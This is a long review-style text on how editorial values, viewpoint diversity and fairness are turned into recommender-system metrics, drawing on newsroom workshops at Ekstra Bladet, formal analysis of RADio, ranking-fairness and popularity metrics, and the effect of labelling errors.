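To turn a list of aspects into a metric, somebody has to decide what the software counts. In a chapter on editorial values in news recommenders, Stray argues that written principles leave this translation to engineers, who then make consequential decisions about values on their own. He wants journalists and technologists to create the metrics and data sets together. Media professionals at a workshop described in AI4Media's *Factsheet Industry workshop* (2023) found editorial values hard to turn into metrics, and harder still when the recommender came from an outside supplier.

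Vrijenhoek and three colleagues, including Helberger, tried the joint approach at the tabloid Ekstra Bladet, which reaches almost 30% of Danes online each week. One of its staff described it as "fast, understandable, critical and sometimes annoying". The researchers held four two-hour workshops, the first three at two-week intervals and the last a few months later. Each had seven to ten participants from the editorial, technical, business and strategy teams, though the balance between teams varied considerably. In the second workshop, where the group settled what the recommenders were for, four of the seven participants were technical and only one was editorial.

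That session produced a separate objective for each part of the site. A block on the front page should offer a good mix of important current topics, and another should show infrequent readers the big stories they had missed. The list below an article should get people to read as many further articles as possible. One score for the whole site would therefore average over lists with different purposes.

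In the third session, participants designed their metrics by answering RADio's three design questions. They came up with topic distribution, surprise, niche interests and newsworthiness. The researchers added three more from the discussion, programmed all seven, and ran them on the output of four recommendation algorithms, using the newspaper's EB-NeRD data.

| Metric | What participants wanted | What the researchers computed | Desired result |
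|---|---|---|---|
| Topic distribution | A mix that feels like Ekstra Bladet | Divergence between the categories in the list and in everything the paper published | Low |
| Surprise | Unfamiliar topics that the reader may still enjoy | Divergence between the topics in the list and in the reader's history | High |
| Niche interests | Specialist stories that reach the right readers | Share of articles in the bottom quarter by page views | High |
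| Newsworthiness | Journalistic quality, above all at the top of the homepage | Share of hard news, such as politics, business and war | High at the top |
| Premium | The paper's own reporting, ahead of agency copy | Share of articles behind the paywall | Some, but not too much |
| Age | No stories that later events have overtaken | Average number of days since publication | Low |
| Page 9 | Lingerie photos only for readers who look for them | Whether readers who get such items have opened them before | Only past readers |

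The metrics as coded often measure only part of what participants wanted. Participants wanted surprise to include some sign that the reader would be interested, but the formula measures only unfamiliarity, so a list made up entirely of topics the reader has always avoided gets the highest score. The niche metric rewards a list of unpopular articles regardless of who receives it. The researchers deliberately made this metric too simple, to give people something to criticise. Other simplifications were due to missing data. EB-NeRD doesn't record whether the newspaper's own staff wrote an article, so the researchers used whether it was behind the paywall as a proxy.

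### The staff see their scores

At the last workshop, eight participants looked at graphs of the results. The researchers asked them whether they understood the graphs, whether each metric matched what they had intended, and whether they could act on it.

The participants rejected the share of hard news as a measure of newsworthiness, although they had proposed it themselves. They first asked whether weather and crime counted as hard news. Then they decided that the distinction was irrelevant, because an article is newsworthy when its topic matters at that moment. For example, drones had long been a niche subject at the paper, but after sightings of Russian drones over Copenhagen, anything about drones was breaking news. The participants also rejected the niche metric, since an article may have had few clicks "because it was just bad", as one of them said.

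If the researchers had stopped after the third session, they could have reported that the newsroom had designed and approved a measure of newsworthiness. But the people who know that value best noticed a gap in the measure's content validity only when they saw the scores. Approval of a definition on paper is therefore weak evidence that a metric is valid, and a newsroom that wants to test a metric should compute it early, even if only roughly.

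A better version would need a list of the topics that matter today, and somebody to keep it up to date. "In Ekstra Bladet, nobody will do that," said one participant. The group suggested using AI instead, but Vrijenhoek points out that this would not let them understand every detail of how the metrics worked, which they had also asked for.

Participants usually read the graphs correctly and chose sensible algorithms when asked which one suited a given objective, but they didn't trust their own reading. "I think I'm not clever enough to interpret this," said one, and a colleague felt the same. The technical staff were uneasy too. One participant wanted to watch the scores for a long time next to familiar site statistics before acting on them, and asked what an editor could change if a number was too low. Vrijenhoek leaves open whether the divergence metrics are too complicated or staff need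 practice. In either case, a valid metric can still have no effect on what readers see.

Some participants at the newspaper also rejected one of the DART ideas. One said it was not the newspaper's job to give every political party equal time, which is close to what Representation requires under the deliberative model. This objection is evidence about the metric's legitimacy, meaning whether the people who would have to use it accept its goal. It doesn't show how well Representation measures the balance between viewpoints.

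### Three evaluations of one newspaper's recommenders

Vrijenhoek compares the workshops with two other evaluations of recommenders at Ekstra Bladet, and all three used different measures. Einarsson and colleagues studied the live system during the 2022 Danish election and compared its selection with the editors' front page. They looked at hard and soft news, which politicians appeared, and the tone of the coverage. The 2024 RecSys Challenge, which the newspaper hosted for outside developers, ranked entries only by how well they predicted clicks. The workshop participants valued reading time as much as clicks and worried about losing readers in the long run.

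Even when two of the attempts shared labels, they used them differently. Einarsson and colleagues took the editors' selection as the standard for hard news, whereas the workshop participants wanted a lot of hard news at the top of the homepage and cared less about the rest of the page.

Several participants told the researchers that they had never before spoken to colleagues from "the other" department. Vrijenhoek suggests that regular meetings might bring their views together, though that may be optimistic. The three attempts also had different purposes, since a competition needs a score that a computer can check for every entry and an election study needs to look at politicians. The staff could still agree on common measures, but because the three attempts disagree, an outsider learns very little from hearing that Ekstra Bladet has evaluated its recommender unless the newspaper also says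 what it measured.

### When staff endorse what suits the business

Employees know their organisation's product but also have a stake in it. Some of the Ekstra Bladet staff's requests, such as the list that maximises further reading, would serve the company's revenue whether or not they helped readers. Vrijenhoek observes that participants mostly kept to familiar ideas, and that a recommender which reflects editorial choices doesn't necessarily benefit society. Van Es and Nguyen ran workshops and interviews at the Dutch publisher DPG Media for *Balancing Needs and Values* and found that aspects which fit immediate business goals tended to get priority. They attribute this to practical reasons rather than bad intentions.

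An example from outside the news shows how an organisation's interest can become a measure of fairness. Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, worked with nine employees of Kiva, a non-profit website that recommends small loans for members of the public to fund. The researchers asked each group for three key indicators of fairness. Among the most popular was lender conversion, which is normally a marketing metric. The employees argued that more active lenders mean more money for borrowers. But the indicator could rise while some borrowers got nothing, because, as one employee conceded, Kiva can't maximise conversion "without privileging some loans over others".

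Borrowers might have objected, but they did not take part. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues explain that privacy rules kept them from contacting lenders, and that language barriers, logistics and ethical concerns were obstacles to recruiting borrowers around the world. The researchers relied on employees to speak for both groups.

In her conclusion, Vrijenhoek accepts that an organisation could manipulate flexible metrics to its own advantage. She argues that to answer the design questions, the organisation must write down what it values and how it measures those values, and that outsiders can then criticise this description without seeing the code. This works only if the organisation publishes the description.

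### Asking the people whom the system recommends

For *Recommend Me?*, Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024) ran four focus groups with six content creators, who post on platforms such as Instagram and TikTok, and seven users of dating apps. None of the thirteen has a say in how these recommenders are designed, but all depend on one to show them or their work to others. The researchers asked about experiences of unfair treatment without defining fairness, then had each person design a metric with a threshold for "fair enough".

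Creators and dating app users had nearly opposite complaints. Creators felt that too few people saw their work. One proposed comparing the average exposure of different demographic groups and calling the platform fair if the averages were within 5% of each other. Dating app users objected to being shown to the wrong people. One woman wanted to meet only women, but men kept seeing her profile, so she designed a metric that counts such impossible matches. A general score for equal exposure would address the creators' complaint much better than hers.

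Some demands were incompatible even within a group. An illustrator thought it fair to ban AI-generated art from Instagram, while another participant made AI-generated art. Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) interviewed musicians about streaming platforms for *What Is Fair?* and found clear agreement on some topics but no clear direction on others.

The focus group participants also made good criticisms of their own metrics. They called their thresholds arbitrary. One feared that developers would stop caring about people's experiences once the number looked right. Another described how a platform could cheat its way to a perfect score by driving a minority away, since nobody from that group would be left to treat unfairly. This last objection concerns consequential validity, and raising it requires no knowledge of the formula.

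Their answers also show a weakness of asking people for their views. One dating app user said that more openness about the algorithm would make an app seem fairer "even if it isn't". If people approve of a metric because it makes them feel well treated, their approval does not show that they are being treated well.

### Editors first, or readers too?

None of the workshops at Ekstra Bladet included readers. Vrijenhoek calls involving them crucial for future work, but defends starting with editors. She argues that current recommenders cannot yet meaningfully incorporate even one dimension of diversity, so somebody has to set priorities, and that editors are trained to foresee how a choice would affect the news as a whole. She also cites studies in which readers struggled to tell diversified lists from ordinary ones, overestimated how much news they consumed, and hardly used the controls recommenders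 offered them. In her view, news organisations must first define the space within which the system operates, and readers can then use the same methods to discuss it.

The case for involving readers is partly one of principle. Vrijenhoek quotes Ekstrand and colleagues, who demand that designers work with the people a system will affect. The case is also practical, because editors know what their audience wants on average but cannot know what each person needs.

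Her evidence about readers is also less conclusive than it looks, because people who can't spot a diversified list may still be able to say what they want from the news. Ekstra Bladet's staff had trouble defining newsworthiness and found the graphs confusing, so the researchers gave them something concrete to criticise. Vrijenhoek expects the same approach to help readers. The Dutch broadcaster already asks its audience for similar judgements in a daily survey, where users rate programmes they have watched on points such as whether several perspectives appeared. Its recommender uses the results.

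Readers would need some preparation, though. Sonboli, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation*, found that very few users had thought about whether a recommender was fair to the people whose items it recommends. After a short discussion, many said this was important to them. They may have realized that they cared about it, or they may have picked up on which answer the interviewer hoped for. Interviews with staff carry the same risk, but editors at least already have views about the news from their work.

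The order in which people join also affects what they can change. Vrijenhoek proposes a dashboard on which editors, and later readers, adjust the weight of each component and immediately see how the recommendations change. If Ekstra Bladet built one from the seven metrics in its workshops, a reader could ask for more surprise or less celebrity news, but not for a better balance between political parties, because none of the seven metrics measures it.

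## Mathematical analysis and simulation of the formulas

The staff of Ekstra Bladet found faults in their metrics by looking at their own site's scores. Other faults can be found in the formula itself, before anyone labels articles or shows editors a graph. Ohsaka and Togashi needed no reader data to object that a list made up of near-duplicates from two opposite extremes can have a high intra-list distance.

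The imaginary front-page score shows what to check in a formula. It is 1 minus the gap between the governing and opposition parties' shares of all mentions. The score can reach both ends of its scale, since an even page gets 1 and a page that mentions only one side gets 0. It also changes when the balance does. If a page has six government mentions and four opposition mentions, switching one from the government to the opposition raises the score from 0.8 to 1. Doubling every mention doesn't affect the balance, and the score stays the same. But the score is unreliable for comparing systems. A page with three mentions cannot score above 0.67, because three mentions can't be divided evenly between two sides, while a page with ten can reach 1.

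### Parties on a line

Vrijenhoek and colleagues chose JS divergence for RADio partly because it passes several such checks, such as having fixed bounds. They also concede that it ignores how categories relate to each other. Two left-wing parties may have more in common than a far-left and a far-right party, but the formula treats every pair of parties as equally different.

Suppose four parties stand in order from left to right, and the reference distribution consists entirely of the second. One list contains only articles about the first party, one place away from the second, and another contains only articles about the fourth, two places away. Neither list shares a category with the reference, so both get the maximum score of 1, which RADio's smoothing lowers to 0.99. The scores are still equal when the lists partly overlap with the reference. If half of each list is about the second party,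 both score 0.56.

Earth mover's distance does distinguish them. It treats the two distributions as piles of earth and gives the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the number of steps it travels. For K categories in a fixed order, the formula is:

EMD(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|, summed over k = 1 to K − 1

F_P(k) is the combined share of the first k categories in P, and F_Q(k) is the same for Q. The list about the first party is 1 step from the reference, and the list about the fourth is 2 steps away. For the half-and-half lists, the distances are 0.5 and 1. Dividing by K − 1, which is 3 here, puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

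A metric that uses distances between parties requires someone to put the parties in order and decide how far apart they are. A party can be on the left on taxes and on the right on immigration, and the steps between neighbours need not be equal. JS divergence avoids these decisions by assuming that all parties are equally far apart, which is also a claim about politics. This assumption is harmless for Fragmentation, because news stories have no natural order. It is a bigger problem for Activation and for Calibration for complexity, where the underlying values are numbers.

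To use JS divergence on numbers, an evaluator first has to sort them into bins, whose boundaries Vrijenhoek and colleagues call arbitrary. Suppose there are two bins for emotional strength, with the boundary at 0.5. If every article in the supply has a strength of 0.49 and every article in the list has 0.51, the Activation score is 1, although no reader could feel the difference. If the supply is at 0.51 and the list at 0.99, the score is 0. Earth mover's distance uses the raw values and gives 0.02 in the first case and 0.48 in the second.

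The number of bins matters as well as their position. Splitting a category into smaller ones can raise a JS divergence or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. If a newsroom refines its labels, its scores will therefore probably rise even if its recommender stays the same. Scores rose in this way when Vrijenhoek and colleagues replaced broad topics with subcategories.

### What chance does to a short list

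If a recommender draws two articles at random from a supply with equal numbers of articles about two parties, half of the time the list contains one article about each party and scores 0, provided both positions count equally. The other half of the time, both articles are about the same party and the list scores 0.558. The average score is 0.28, although the selection is unbiased.

Longer lists come closer to the supply, but slowly. RADio's rank weights make the problem worse, because the first article alone then accounts for much of the list. These are the average scores of random lists from the same even supply:

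| Articles in the list | Equal weights | RADio's rank weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

More categories also raise the score. With four equally common parties and equal weights, random two-article lists average 0.60. Even the best possible pair scores 0.56, because two articles cannot cover four parties.

A newsroom that compares a two-article box with a ten-article homepage block could therefore conclude that the box is less balanced, even though both draw fairly from the same supply. The effect may also partly explain why a random recommender scored 0.26 on Representation in RADio's own tests, although it should mirror the supply.

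A similar effect seems to occur when Vrijenhoek and colleagues compute Calibration on the current list together with each user's earlier ones. Scores fell by 0.06 on average for the neural recommenders and by 0.03 for the random recommender, which learns nothing about users, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a system is serving its readers better over time. The researchers explain that a longer list is more likely to include the small categories whose absence the formula penalises heavily. Calibration scores were also lower for people with longer reading histories. The recommender may have a better model of their interests, or their histories may contain more categories, and the score alone can't show which explanation is right.

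An evaluator can correct for this with little computation by drawing a thousand random lists of the same length from the same supply, scoring them, and reporting how far the recommender's average score lies above or below theirs. This works only for averages over many lists. A score of 0.56 for a single two-article list is almost no evidence of bias, since an unbiased system produces that score half of the time.

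### Rankings with a bias of known size

In a simulation, the researcher sets the bias and can compare it with the metric's score. On a real website the true bias is unknown, so nobody can tell whether a score of 0.3 is too high. *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics* (Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju, 2020) uses simulation to test metrics for search results, which, like recommendation lists, few people read far down.

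The running example is whether zoos should exist. Each simulated ranking contained 700 documents, represented only by labels from −3 (close all zoos) to +3 (open more). The simulation used three supplies of documents, with 300, 240 and 180 opposing documents. A weighted lottery filled each ranking from the top, with a weight of 1.0001 − b for every opposing document and 1.0001 + b for every other one. At b = 0, the viewpoint has no influence on rank. At b = −1, nearly all the opposing documents come first, and at b = 1, nearly all come last. The simulation covered 21 values of b, with 1,000 rankings for each combination of value and supply.

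The metrics all follow one template:

Score = (1/Z) × Σ F(i) / log₂(i + 1), summed over i = 1 to N

F(i) compares the first i documents with the whole ranking, the logarithm gives early positions more weight, and Z is meant to scale the result to between 0 and 1. For nDD, F(i) is the absolute difference between the share of opposing documents in the top i and their share overall. nDR does the same with the ratio of opposing to other documents, and nDKL uses the KL divergence. A fourth metric, nDJS, uses the JS divergence over all seven labels. The researchers tested it by ranking documents with a single opposing label higher or lower.

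| Metric | No bias | Opposing documents first | Opposing documents last |
|---|---|---|---|
| nDD | 0.08 | 1 | 0.55 to 0.85 |
| nDR | 0.04 | above 1 | 0.19 to 0.24 |
| nDKL | 0.03 | 1 | 0.40 to 0.78 |
| nDJS (one label) | 0.03 | 0.18 to 0.21 | 0.07 to 0.09 |

(For nDJS, the paper's prose swaps the last two columns, but its formula for the weights settles which is which.)

All four metrics were lowest without bias and rose as the bias grew in either direction, so they pass the most basic test. None of them reached 0, however, because the short-list effect occurs even in a ranking of 700 documents. Every score includes the top document alone, the top two and so on, and a single document can never match a mixed supply.

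The last column shows the more troubling result. With 180 opposing documents, nDD is 1 when they fill the top of the ranking but only 0.55 when they fill the bottom, where someone who reads the first 500 results never sees an argument against zoos. Draws and colleagues explain that when a group is small, a run of documents from the other side is less surprising. This is statistically correct, but an evaluator who wants to protect a minority view will usually worry most about it being ranked at the bottom, and for the same strength of bias the metrics give that case the lower score. That score falls further as the minority gets smaller, so scores for two topics with different proportions of opposing documents are not comparable either.

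In the simulation, nDR also rose above 1, its supposed maximum, and Draws and colleagues advise against using it. The cause seems to be how the formula handles a top i made up entirely of opposing documents. The ratio then has a denominator of 0, so the ratio is set to 0. A top ten with ten documents against zoos therefore counts as if it had no opposing documents. In the evenly labelled supply, where the overall ratio is 0.75, F(10) is 0.75 for this list. If a supporter replaces one of the ten opponents, the ratio becomes 9 and F(10) rises to 8.25, so the more balanced list gets a bias score eleven times as high.

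Draws and colleagues recommend nDD when the bias is mild or the opposing group is small, and nDKL when the bias is strong and the groups are closer in size. An evaluator doesn't know beforehand how strong the bias is, so it makes sense to compute both. They state that they assumed every document had one viewpoint and was labeled correctly, and that they tested nDJS on only one of many patterns of bias.

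### A metric with an ordered scale

The four metrics in the simulation compare the top of a ranking with the rest of it, so if nine documents in ten support zoos, a top ten with one opponent is fair. Draws, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results*, adopted the deliberative ideal of equal space instead, and built a metric called nDVB that makes use of the order of the stances. It has three parts:

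- Polarity bias is the average stance divided by 3, so it runs from −1 to 1. Ten mildly favourable documents get 0.33 and ten strongly favourable ones get 1.
- Stance bias is the JS divergence between the stances in the list and an even spread over all seven, divided by its maximum.
- Logic bias asks, within each stance, whether the documents give a range of reasons, such as moral, economic or practical ones. It is also a normalised JS divergence.

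The metric computes each part for the top item, the top two and so on, combines the results with a rank discount, and takes a weighted average of the three parts. The score gets a minus sign if the list leans against the proposal.

Polarity bias and stance bias each capture differences that the other misses. A list with five documents at −3 and five at +3 has a polarity bias of 0, but its stance bias reflects the lack of documents in the middle. Stance bias ignores the order of the stance values, so it is 1 both for a list entirely at +1 and for a list entirely at +3, while polarity bias differs between the two lists.

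Combining the three parts into one score creates a new problem. Draws and colleagues collected the top 50 results for 15 queries from two real search engines, and experts labelled them. For the query "atheism vs theism", nDVB was −0.32 on one engine and 0.32 on the other, which the researchers cite as an example of opposite bias. But the polarity scores behind those figures were −0.07 and 0.03, so both lists were almost neutral. Nearly all of the 0.32 came from the other two parts, which have no direction, and the small polarity scores determined the sign. A list that moves from just below neutral to just above it can therefore go most of the way from −0.32 to 0.32 without any noticeable change in content.

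The short-list effect also appears here. Draws and colleagues state that stance bias is always high for the first one or two results, since these can't cover seven stances. The best possible pair scores 0.74. Across the 30 lists, the average size of nDVB was 0.47 for the top 10 and 0.33 for the top 50. The researchers take this decline as a sign that the metric behaves as expected, and warn that the results people look at are often much more biased than the longer list. They may be right, but some decline would occur in unbiased rankings too, and they do not report how much.

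### Fairness scores that cannot reach their limits

The most systematic analysis of this kind covers metrics of item fairness, the value that every song, film or article should get a reasonable share of the recommendations. In *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2023) collected eight measures that depend only on how often a system recommends each item, and analysed each formula.

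Two of them are simple enough to calculate by hand. Let n be the number of items in the catalogue, and let c be the number of users to whom the system recommends a given item. Jain's index is:

Jain = (Σ c)² / (n × Σ c²), summed over all items

Qualification Fairness (QF) is the share of the catalogue that the system recommends at least once:

QF = number of different items recommended / n

Suppose a music service has ten songs and three listeners, and recommends three songs to each. The first listener gets A, B and C, the second A, B and D, and the third A, E and F. Song A appears three times, B twice, and C, D, E and F once each, which makes nine recommendations. Jain's index is 81 / (10 × 17), or 0.48, and QF is 6/10, or 0.60. A higher score means a fairer result on both measures, and both nominally run from 0 to 1.

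Neither measure can reach 0 or 1. A score of 0 would require the service to recommend nothing. The worst it can realistically do is to give everyone the same three songs, and both measures are then 0.30. The highest possible score is 0.90, because nine places cannot hold ten songs. With a fourth listener there are twelve places, but two songs then have to appear twice, so the highest possible Jain's index is again 0.90. Rampisela and colleagues call this non-realisability and found it in all eight measures. For some of them, nobody has a formula for the limits that a system can reach.

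The other four limitations affect one measure each:

- QF is insensitive to quantity. It would still be 0.60 if song A went to a million listeners and the other five songs to one each.
- An entropy measure is undefined whenever the system leaves any item out, because the formula then contains the logarithm of 0. Most recommenders leave many items out.
- A measure called FSat counts the items that get at least their equal share, rounded down to a whole number. With nine places for ten songs, that share is 0, so every song passes and the score is a perfect 1 whatever the service recommends.
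- VoCD compares the exposure of similar items, so its score depends on how the evaluator represents similarity. The same recommendations can look perfectly fair with one representation and unfair with another.

The main correction is to rescale a measure so that 0 stands for the worst result the system could really produce and 1 for the best:

Corrected score = (score − worst possible) / (best possible − worst possible)

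| Measure | Original score | Worst possible | Best possible | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain's index | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| QF | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

After rescaling, the music service's middling Jain score is much closer to the worst case than to the best. Rescaling doesn't change which of two recommenders scores better if they serve the same listeners from the same catalogue with lists of the same length. It matters when someone interprets a score on its own, as Rampisela and colleagues show that several earlier studies did, or compares datasets of different sizes. They also redefined the entropy measure so that it always gives a result. They could not fix QF's insensitivity, so they recommend using another measure. They consider the faults of FSat and VoCD impossible to fix because these faults follow from the idea behind each measure.

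Even when a measure has the correct limits, its scores can be hard to interpret. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this study, describes two measures that both run from 0 (fairest) to 1 (least fair). For the same set of systems, one gave scores between 0 and 0.04 and the other between 0.6 and 1. A reader would judge the systems either fair or moderately to highly unfair, depending on which measure they saw.

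The thesis then covers measures that combine fairness with relevance. Even exposure is an odd goal on its own, since a film service could spread recommendations more evenly by sending niche films to people who will dislike them. Joint measures therefore also consider whether an item suits the people who see it, for example by comparing each item's exposure with its relevance. Rampisela again identifies five theoretical limitations. Unreachable limits and undefined scores recur, and adding relevance creates new faults, as several measures are affected by relevant items below the cut-off, which the user never sees.

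She also proposes an alternative to combining fairness and relevance in one formula. For a given dataset, an evaluator can work out the Pareto frontier, which is the set of results where neither fairness nor relevance can be increased without reducing the other. A system's score is its distance from that frontier. Unlike a fixed scale from 0 to 1, this score takes account of what is possible with the data. It still depends on the fairness measure used for one axis, so that measure has to be sound.

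### Requirements for a measure of popularity

Rampisela and colleagues started from existing formulas and searched for faults. In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) first used measurement theory, including the work of Jacobs and Wallach, to decide what a good measure must do, and then checked the existing measures.

Schirmer and colleagues study popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to favour items that are already popular. They point out that researchers use the term for three things: how popular the recommended items are overall, how unevenly recommendations are spread over the catalogue (which Jain's index measures), and how far the popularity of a user's recommendations differs from that of the user's past choices. They adopt the third meaning and derive five requirements. For content validity, a measure should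 register the direction of the difference, its size, and any difference in spread. It should also allow comparisons between datasets of different scale, so that comparisons are stable across contexts, and for reliability, a single extremely popular item should not distort it.

They applied the requirements to three existing measures. Popularity lift is the relative difference between the average popularity of a user's recommendations and of her history. The log difference subtracts the average logarithms. User popularity deviation (UPD) sorts items into low, medium and high popularity and takes the JS divergence, which makes it a close relative of Calibration in RADio. These are their verdicts, along with those for two measures of their own, PCE and a calibration curve:

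| Requirement | Popularity lift | Log difference | UPD | PCE | Calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Size | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spread | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independence from scale | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness to extremes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comparing average popularity can miss differences in spread. If a listener's history consists of one song with 100 plays and one with 900, and the service recommends only songs with 500 plays, the averages are equal and popularity lift is 0, although she gets neither the obscure music nor the hits that she likes. The log difference would also be 0 if the service recommended only songs with 300 plays.

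UPD fails for the same reasons as RADio. If a user's history falls entirely in the middle bin, recommending only hits and recommending only rarities both score 1, because JS divergence ignores the order of the bins. Schirmer and colleagues attribute the equal scores to the symmetry of JS divergence. Symmetry can't be the whole explanation, because KL divergence is not symmetric but also ignores bin order, and it would give the two cases equal scores too. UPD also misses any change within a bin, however large.

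The conclusion about how scale affects the log difference is also doubtful. If every song's play count doubles, both average logarithms rise by the same amount, so their difference doesn't change.

The new measures compare the popularity distributions of the recommended songs and the listener's history at several points. At the halfway point, for example, half of the recommended songs might have fewer than 500 plays. The evaluator then checks what share of the songs in the listener's history have fewer than 500. If the share is 80%, the recommendations are too popular for her, and the gap is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The calibration curve plots these shares for all the chosen points, and the popularity calibration error (PCE) is the average of the squared gaps.

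Squaring removes the sign, so PCE fails the first requirement set for it. This was a deliberate choice, because if the sign remained, a service that gave half its users too many hits and the other half too few could average out at zero and look perfect. PCE also only partly meets the requirement for size, because it uses only the order of the songs. Once every recommended song is more popular than everything in the listener's history, the score is the same whether the recommendations have slightly more plays or a thousand times as many. This insensitivity also makes PCE robust to extreme hits, so the second and fifth requirements are in tension.

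Reducing popularity bias in one sense can increase it in another. On the MovieLens-1M film ratings, Schirmer and colleagues steered a recommender away from popular films by the same amount for every user. The average log popularity of the recommendations fell by 7%, an improvement under the first meaning, but PCE rose from 0.211 to 0.434, so the bias more than doubled under the third. The unmodified recommender had tended to suggest films that were less popular than those its users had watched, and the correction widened that gap.

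### The limits of formal checks

How much a failed check matters depends on the use. nDR's treatment of zero is a fault in any setting, because it makes a nine-to-one split score worse than ten to nil, which no understanding of balance supports. JS divergence ignores the order of categories, so it is unsuitable for measuring distance between left and right, but it can still measure whether two readers get the same news stories. Neither UPD nor PCE indicates direction, which is a serious gap for a service that wants to know whether to recommend more hits or fewer.

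A passed check is weaker evidence, because the mathematics doesn't depend on what the labels mean. Suppose an evaluator takes a balance metric with correct limits, an ordered scale and a correction for short lists, and replaces each article's stance on the fuel tax with the length of its headline. Every proof would still hold, and a simulation like the one about zoos would give the same results, but the score would no longer measure anything about viewpoints. Likewise, a recommender could have a perfect PCE because it reproduces a history that an earlier, hit-driven recommender shaped. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that a user's true preference is unknown and that they estimate it from past behaviour.

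Rampisela points out that most measures of individual fairness do not match the usual definition, which is that similar individuals should be treated similarly. These measures compare all individuals, whether or not they are similar. Rescaling such a measure would make its scores easier to read, but they would still describe equality among all individuals.

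## Checks on the labels that the metrics count

Researchers need to check the substitutes they use to measure viewpoints. A person or a program first reads each article and labels the party, opinion or tone it contains. The metric is calculated from these labels, so its scores can be no more valid than the labels are. Researchers can test the labelling separately by comparing the labels with the judgement of careful readers.

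### What the software behind RADio counts

When Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested RADio on Microsoft's news data, the articles came with topic categories, and software added the other labels. Some of this labeling was fairly mechanical, such as using a readability formula to rate complexity and a clustering program to group articles with similar wording from a three-day window into one news story. RADio's remaining three metrics need labels that require interpretation, for which the researchers used simple substitutes.

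For Activation, a program called TextBlob rates the wording of each article from negative to positive, and the metric uses the absolute value of that rating. This catches openly emotional language, whether it is praise or condemnation. But Vrijenhoek explains that psychologists distinguish how pleasant an emotion is from how strongly it rouses people. Boredom is unpleasant but doesn't rouse people, so a harsh review of a dull conference could score as high as a call to protest. TextBlob also averages over words, so a report that calls a police operation "horrific" and the protesters' courage "wonderful" can score near 0, like a neutral text.

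For Representation, software finds the names in an article and looks them up in Wikidata, a public database, to see which belong to politicians or parties. This detects well-known politicians but misses the views of everyone else. The lookup accepts approximate matches, so it can recognize a politician whose first name has been shortened, but it can also match a footballer to a senator with a similar name. It doesn't count a local councillor who has no entry. Vrijenhoek warns that software must not systematically miss one type of opinion or opinion holder, and a database of prominent people is likely to miss new movements and local parties.

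Alternative Voices counts anyone whom the software recognises as a person but cannot link to a Wikipedia page as a minority voice. This measures lack of fame, though some of the people it catches do belong to marginalised groups. It counts a police spokesman from the ethnic majority if he has no page, and misses the famous leader of a minority organisation. Vrijenhoek and colleagues themselves call the approach "largely oversimplified". Guessing ethnicity or gender from names would be more direct, but Vrijenhoek points out that software that does this usually allows only two genders and so misclassifies transgender people.

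The researchers also admit that they could not determine the quality of these labels, because they had no correct answers to check them against. They noticed that metrics with simple labels showed clear differences between recommenders, while metrics with complicated labels did not. For example, the four neural models all had average Alternative Voices scores between 0.036 and 0.041. The scores alone can't show whether the models treat minority voices alike or label errors hide the differences.

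### What label errors do to a comparison

Suppose that 10% of the people mentioned in the supply are minority voices, and that a recommender raises their share to 20% in its lists. The software finds 80% of the minority voices and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. The measured share is then:

Measured share = 0.8 × true share + 0.1 × (1 − true share)

| | True share | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Measured share |
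|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | 10% | 8% | 9% | 17% |
| Lists | 20% | 16% | 8% | 24% |

The recommender has doubled the share of minority voices, but the measured share rises by only about two fifths. More than half of the people in the supply whom the software flags as minority voices are not. These labelling errors lower RADio's score for the difference between lists and supply, computed without rank weights, from 0.12 to 0.07.

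As long as the error rates are the same everywhere, they make differences look smaller but don't reverse them. An evaluator who knows the rates can also correct the measured share by subtracting 0.1 and dividing the result by 0.7. To learn the rates, somebody has to label a sample by hand, and rare labels require a larger sample. A sample of 100 people from the supply contains only about ten minority voices. If the software finds eight of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 49% to 94%.

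Error rates that differ between recommenders are a bigger problem, because they can reverse a comparison. Suppose a second recommender recommends more local news, which mentions many people without Wikipedia pages, and the software wrongly labels 20% of the majority voices in its lists as minority voices. If the true share of minority voices in those lists is 10%, the measured share is 26%. The second recommender then appears to include more minority voices than the first, which scored 24% with a true share of 20%.

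Labelling errors can also cancel out, leaving the total correct. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three small language models on tweets that people had already labelled. One model, Zephyr, labelled 43.0% of the tweets as hate speech, the same share as in the human labels, even though it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. These errors cancelled out only because 43% of the tweets were hateful. If 20% had been hateful, the same error rates would have given an estimate of 33%. Kotte therefore recommends checking both kinds of error on a hand-labelled sample, not just the total.

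### How closely language models agree with human coders

Vrijenhoek suggests that language models could supply the detailed labels that diverse recommendation needs, if researchers are honest about where the models fall short. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, describe an earlier attempt in which GPT-3.5 identified frames in television transcripts with only 43% accuracy. A frame is the angle from which a text presents an issue, such as its causes or its moral side, and Dattawad and colleagues use frames to diversify news recommendations. *Disagreement is Disappearing on U.S. Cable Debate Shows* (2025) reports better results on the related task of deciding whether guests and hosts agree. A language model trained for the task reached 89% accuracy, compared with barely 55% for an older type of model. But the researchers had removed unclear examples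 from the data as they went along, so ordinary conversation may be harder.

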